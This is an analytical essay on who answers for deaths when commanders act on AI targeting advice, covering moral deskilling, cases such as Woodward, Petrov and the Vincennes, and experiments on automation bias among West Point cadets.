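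Filler is much less willing to excuse the commander. He compares the commander to a warship captain who is asleep when the crew causes a collision. The navy relieves the captain because he was supposed to build a crew that could act responsibly without constant supervision. Filler also holds that commanders who can't explain when a system is reliable haven't earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. They don't need to follow every calculation, since human decisions in battle are often opaque too, but they must be able to predict the system's effects, so he thinks a simpler system may be ethically better than a more advanced one that nobody understands. He also holds commanders responsible if they reject a tool that would have spared civilians.

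The captain had some say over how the crew trained and who stood watch, but the officer in The Cove's example had no influence over the partner's model. By Filler's own standard, that officer should never have been in a position to approve the strike without knowing the system's limits. This supports his claim that any gap results from institutional choice, but it also means much of the blame belongs to whoever made that choice. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) describes a real accountability gap, with responsibility spread among designers, operators and policymakers, but thinks institutions can address it. Chateigner proposes measures that include named accountability roles and audits with undisclosed benchmarks, and concludes from eight cases between 1988 and 2025 that no single safeguard is enough.

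It seems fair to make commanders explain why they acted on a recommendation, and to blame them for ignoring a warning or skipping a check they had time to make. It isn't fair to blame them for a fault that only the developers or testers could have found. Whetham can accept this, but his position then requires the ministry to hold developers and testers to account as readily as it would a commander.

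### The law and the Geneva talks

In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), UK ministers agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. They argued that existing law prohibits the irresponsible conduct that worried the Lords committee, and that new technology is used within an established system of safety duty holders, rules of engagement and the chain of command. They refused the committee's request to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons because they feared that campaigners would use one as the starting point for a ban.

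This is a reasonable view of what armed forces may do, but it doesn't show that someone will answer for every death that seems wrongful. Jenks points out that the law of armed conflict tolerates some civilian deaths and gives the victims of lawful attacks no remedy. A strike based on faulty data about civilians could be lawful if the commander reasonably relied on the information available. The victims' families might then have nobody to hold liable, even if the law had no gap in its rules.

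Elke Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, thinks the debate has become too narrow. She argues that scholars have written a great deal about the responsibility gap without resolving it in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. Much of the work on "responsible AI" is about meeting legal requirements, but a lawful attack can still be unethical. Schwarz traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. She sees responsibility as a relationship between people, in which those who use force must treat everyone affected as human beings, not data points.

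This criticism of the command case is fair. The developers identify the people whom the system might affect, but the case study gives a dead civilian's relatives no way to demand an explanation. The commander apparently answers to the armed forces. In his Australian review, Whetham similarly wrote that the voices of the victims and their families were missing. But he does not reduce ethics to law. In the same review, he complained that soldiers got briefings on the law of war while education in handling ambiguous situations went almost entirely to officers.

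Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and have mandated a group of experts to formulate elements of an international instrument. According to The Cove, forty-two states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement to the group in September 2025, and Australia was not among them. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding instrument. Moffett reports that after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, the United Nations and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans. Even a binding instrument might not cover the toolkit's case, because software that only recommends a strike to a commander is not an autonomous weapon.

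## Whether delegation erodes the judgement that accountability needs

Holding commanders accountable for acting on a machine's advice makes sense only if they can tell when the advice is bad. Whetham discussed this problem in a 2019 essay with Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, for the college's blog Defence in Depth. They were less worried about killer robots, the subject of much of the public discussion, than about commanders who become too sure of themselves because a computer has given them an answer.

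The official British position was that a person would always be in the loop for life-or-death decisions, or at least watching and able to intervene. Whetham and Payne objected that some defensive systems have to react faster than any human supervisor can. They expected autonomy to "creep in" through these systems whatever governments promised, and they doubted that it would stay limited to defence, because there is no firm definition of a defensive weapon and no state wants to fall behind.

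Whetham and Payne did not assume that people make better ethical decisions than machines. They thought that in most situations, anything that follows a few straightforward rules will do better than human experts. Machines also don't get angry or tired, and the two considered tiredness the biggest single cause of bad ethical decisions. If one machine makes a mistake, linked machines can learn from it almost immediately. An armed force that only wanted to raise the average standard of its decisions might therefore do well to hand many of them to machines.

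### Woodward and Petrov

Whetham and Payne replied that the exceptional cases matter most, and gave two examples. During the Falklands War of 1982, an aircraft approached the British fleet on an intercept course, with a flight profile that looked hostile. The law and the rules of engagement both allowed Admiral Woodward, who commanded the task force, to shoot it down. He held fire, and the aircraft turned out to be a Brazilian airliner flying from Durban to Rio de Janeiro. The other example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning screen showed a nuclear attack on the USSR in 1983. He refused to believe the data and did not report an attack. Whetham and Payne think a report would probably have led to a Soviet launch, though officers above Petrov would still have had to decide.

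The rules permitted Woodward to fire, but he still had to judge whether the aircraft was hostile and whether firing was wise. A machine that fires whenever an aircraft meets its criteria doesn't make that further judgement. Whetham and Payne couldn't see how anyone would build one that kept reassessing the situation once the criteria were met. Developers could add airline routes to the criteria, but that would only help with airliners, not with other situations nobody had anticipated.

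Petrov's problem was closer to that of a commander given an AI recommendation, because he had to judge whether to trust the instrument. In both cases a person could have followed the procedure and still made a terrible mistake.

Two successes are not enough to support the argument. People remember Woodward and Petrov because they were right, and an admiral who held fire on a real attacker might have lost a ship. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

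People can also trust a machine too much even when they make the final decision. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) describes two incidents in which operators of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". People have therefore rightly doubted a machine, wrongly doubted one and wrongly trusted one, but a handful of cases is not enough to tell which is most common.

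The cases of Woodward and Petrov show that a person sometimes catches an error the procedure would have let through. That check is most valuable where a single mistake could be catastrophic, as in Petrov's case. It is harder to defend in a missile attack on a ship, where the crew could die if someone hesitates for a few seconds.

### Misplaced confidence and the virtue of patience

Whetham and Payne compared commanders to drivers who follow their satnav into a river. This is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence shows it is wrong. But they worried less about wrong answers than about the temptation to act with certainty on "an answer" when caution would be better. Military planners have long wanted to see through the fog of war, and AI seems to offer this. Yet uncertainty has also made them careful, and Whetham and Payne feared what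 might happen without that uncertainty in a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis.

Better software would not necessarily solve this problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen a system get hundreds of targets right has little reason to check the next one. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has suggested building machines that are uncertain about their instructions and ask what people want before acting. Whetham and Payne thought this might work, or might produce "indecisive ditherers".

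For examples of useful caution, they referred readers to the chapter on patience in *Military Virtues* (2019), which Whetham co-edited. Woodward needed patience, though it is less obviously a soldier's virtue than courage. He was willing to wait even when he had permission to act and waiting could have led to deaths. An armed force can't write a rule that tells officers exactly when to wait, so it has to rely partly on their character.

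This helps to explain Whetham's interest in discussion cards. If judgement is a habit, soldiers need to practise it, and arguing over his Military Ethics playing cards lets them practise looking for reasons against their first answer. Whetham and Payne don't present the cards as a cure for automation bias, and an officer who reasons well over a card game may not do so when a missile seems to be on its way.

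### Vallor's argument about moral deskilling

If officers learn to judge by practising, they may lose that practice when machines take over their decisions. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, calls the resulting loss of moral skill "moral deskilling", a term that no known text by Whetham uses. Vallor's argument gives a reason, missing from Whetham's essay with Payne, to expect human judgement to get worse over time.

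Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues through habit. Someone becomes honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first by copying an honest person, until they can judge whom to tell, when and how much. Virtue requires this skill, because someone who means well but lacks it will often do the wrong thing. It also requires acting reliably and for the right reasons, which a skilled person may fail to do.

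Soldiers develop moral skill by deciding whom to attack, when, and with how much force. Once a machine makes those decisions, the soldier becomes a supervisor, and Vallor thinks supervision exercises a much narrower set of skills. One person may have to watch dozens or hundreds of machines, with a fraction of a second to veto an attack and no time to investigate.

Vallor argues that people are qualified to overrule a decision only if they have often made decisions of the same kind themselves and had others correct their mistakes. The first supervisors of autonomous weapons may have this experience from earlier wars, but their successors may not. An army could then keep a human on the loop and hold them accountable for a job they never had a chance to learn.

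Vallor thinks the loss would be serious even if the machines killed fewer civilians. Ideals of military virtue restrain soldiers in battle, distinguish them from mercenaries and criminals, and make it easier for former enemies to live together afterwards. She compares the loss to that of craft skills, which many people regret even when factories make equally good products. This is the least persuasive part of her argument, because a family whose lives depended on the more accurate machine would probably care more about its accuracy than about a soldier's character.

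Her argument also challenges Whetham's methods. She doubts that textbooks or professional education can produce moral skill without real practice. Even simulators may lack the necessary "moral gravity", and playing cards have less of it than simulators. She would prefer armed forces to automate only tasks that people consistently do very badly, and to leave soldiers plenty of other decisions. AI could also help soldiers practise by pointing out morally important features of a battlefield or giving them feedback on their habits.

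Vallor has no measurements of soldiers' moral skill, and she accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question. Computers have often freed workers from filing and copying for more demanding work. An officer who no longer has to plot aircraft by hand might have more time to work out what they are.

### Do individuals or institutions lose the skill?

Sigurd Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, thinks Vallor is worried about the wrong people. On his reading, her argument assumes that military virtue is a separate kind of virtue that soldiers can learn only in war. But most modern soldiers see too little combat to form habits from it. If people could learn to judge the use of force only in combat, civilian control of the armed forces would also be hard to justify, since most civilians have never fought.

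Hovd argues against Vallor by citing one of Vallor's own heroes, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai in Vietnam. Thompson landed between the advancing troops and fleeing civilians to stop the killing. Hovd points out that Thompson grew up in a family that valued integrity and condemned racism, and that he had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. These experiences may have prepared him at least as well as the army did. Hovd suggests that someone like Thompson could also supervise autonomous weapons.

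This reply only partly succeeds. Thompson could see a massacre from his helicopter, and a decent person needs no special training to recognise one. It takes more experience to know that a radar track is suspicious or that a confidence score rests on old data. A supervisor of good character might want to check but still not know what to look for.

Hovd's own account of deskilling concerns what happens to an institution when technology changes the scale of its actions. He compares this to basketball, where officials have widened the lane near the basket so that very tall players' abilities, though unchanged, count for less. Similarly, drones made air strikes cheaper and safer for the United States, so it could carry out many more of them. Harold Koh, legal adviser to the State Department, defended the strikes by arguing that the technology itself was not unlawful. Hovd thinks this reasoning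 missed the effect of the whole campaign on people who lived with armed drones overhead. A drone operator might judge every strike carefully and never see that effect. Hovd therefore expects the loss of ethical understanding to be most serious among military leaders.

Whetham could accept much of this argument, since his Australian review found failures throughout an institution. The argument would also make the education of senior officers especially important. But Hovd sees little harm in moving ethical knowledge from individual professionals into technology and procedures, provided the institution keeps it. Whetham and Payne would be less comfortable with that, because they doubted that anyone could put judgement like Woodward's into a machine.

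Andrew Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, are more optimistic about individuals. They respond partly to Sparrow, who argued that drone pilots far from the battlefield have little use for courage, loyalty, honour or mercy. In 2023, Ukrainian drone pilots hunted a Russian conscript, Ruslan Anitin, through his trenches until he raised his hands and begged for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated, and after a brief discussion their officers ordered them to take him prisoner. One pilot said he had felt sorry for Anitin even though he was an enemy.

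The case shows that a person can feel compassion through a screen. It is less informative about delegation, because people flew the drones and decided whether to strike. They were not necessarily safe either, since many Ukrainian pilots work close to the front. If software had chosen the target and attacked in a second or two, nobody would have had time to feel sorry for him.

Rebera and Wood argue that soldiers far from danger often have more time and less stress, so armed forces should expect better decisions from them. That seems right for remote pilots but not for commanders whose AI system has sped up the battle. They also want soldiers to learn when to doubt an algorithm, and to give proper weight to what comrades, especially subordinates, tell them. For example, a junior analyst who thinks the software is wrong can help only if the commander listens.

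*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (Güneysu, 2026) restates Vallor's worry in much stronger terms. Güneysu draws on Herbert Kelman, who argued in 1973 that people take part in massacres more readily when an authority approves the killing, the work becomes routine and the victims no longer seem human. He expects soldiers to treat a successful AI system like a seasoned soldier whose orders they needn't question. They would then check its output as a matter of routine and see the people it killed as numbers.

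Whetham's main example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza. He relies on the journalist Yuval Abraham, who quoted a source saying that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected fighters. The source reported spending about twenty seconds on a target, mostly to check that it was a man. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

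The war in Gaza is weak evidence of moral deskilling. Abraham was describing the early stages of the war, but deskilling should take years, as people lose practice or never get it. Careless approval after a few weeks looks more like automation bias or a policy of accepting more civilian deaths. Güneysu also blames the Israeli army's culture and rules of engagement, and says more research is needed to establish how much AI contributed to dehumanisation.

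Some critics reject the prediction altogether. Nigel Biggar expects soldiers to become "differently skilled", and Guha and Galliott call Vallor's claim speculative. Güneysu replies that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian work such as nursing, so we should expect it in armed forces too. That is a good reason to look for deskilling there, but Vallor's own remarks about computers show that automation doesn't affect every occupation in the same way.

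### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers have measured automation bias more directly than moral deskilling. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. The adviser was described as either an AI or a human analyst.

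The comparison group was 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. They were drawn from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate error rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for other differences.

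This is encouraging for Whetham, but it doesn't show that military education made the difference. West Point selects its cadets, and they were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so the public had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so ability probably isn't the whole explanation. But participants' knowledge and experience of AI didn't predict their errors, which counts against the idea that teaching cadets about AI protected them.

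Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. The number of trials is about what we would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the participant had already given the right answer and so had no reason to change it. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. If the figure is right, whatever protected the cadets from trusting the AI when it was wrong did not help them accept its advice when it was right. Rejecting correct information was the mistake made on the Vincennes.

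The cadets did respond to information about reliability. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was supposedly still under way. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Officers should pay attention to testing in this way, although the advisers described as well tested were wrong just as often as the others.

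Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested something closer to the moral decision. In two experiments, participants had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in simulated images and decide whether to kill, with advice from a robot. They reversed their decisions when the robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference, and participants trusted the most humanlike version only slightly more.

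No one could die in any of these experiments, and Kahn and colleagues did not test whether people fail to act when a machine raises no alarm. All the experiments measured trust over a short session, so they can't show whether officers lose the ability to make sound judgements after ten years of working with AI, as Vallor fears. They do support Whetham and Payne by showing that people can give up a sound judgement quickly.

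### Education as a remedy

Horowitz and Kahn's earlier results suggest that a little education could do harm. They found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People who knew something about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew a lot were better at judging when to trust it. A short briefing on a new targeting system might therefore make officers more confident in it without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

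The Dutch armed forces have been moving their ethics teaching away from rules and towards character. In *Military Ethics Education For Technology-Immersed Battlefields*, Pluis, Oomen and colleagues (2026) studied how participants experienced the Trainer Course in Military Ethics and asked whether the teaching was keeping up with technology. They recommend more practical work, such as case studies, because ethics is partly a skill. They also recommend more effort to keep the material up to date.

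That advice supports Whetham's preference for cases and discussion, but the study can't show that such teaching improves decisions. People may enjoy a course and believe they have learned from it without behaving differently when a machine gives them a target. Pluis and colleagues call for a larger sample and for measurements before and after the course. *What Sticks*, an earlier evaluation of a Dutch course for ethics trainers, used interviews with participants six to twelve months after the course. Participants had had time to try out what they had learned, but the evaluation still relied on their own view of their moral competence.

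AI may also change the training itself. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* distinguishes simulated virtue, where a cadet learns to produce answers that look ethical, from internalised virtue, which survives pressure. If software rewards the approved answer, a cadet may learn to give it without internalising the virtue. The article therefore recommends that teachers keep debriefing cadets after exercises. Whetham's cards have an advantage over such software if the discussion is good, because other soldiers can ask for reasons and object to them.

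A better test of education would combine the Dutch question with the West Point method. Researchers could randomly assign officers to an ethics course and give them a mix of good and bad AI recommendations before the course, soon after it, and again after several years of working with such systems. They would need to count both the bad recommendations officers accepted and the good ones they rejected. The later results would also help test Vallor's prediction, especially if some officers had spent those years making the decisions themselves.
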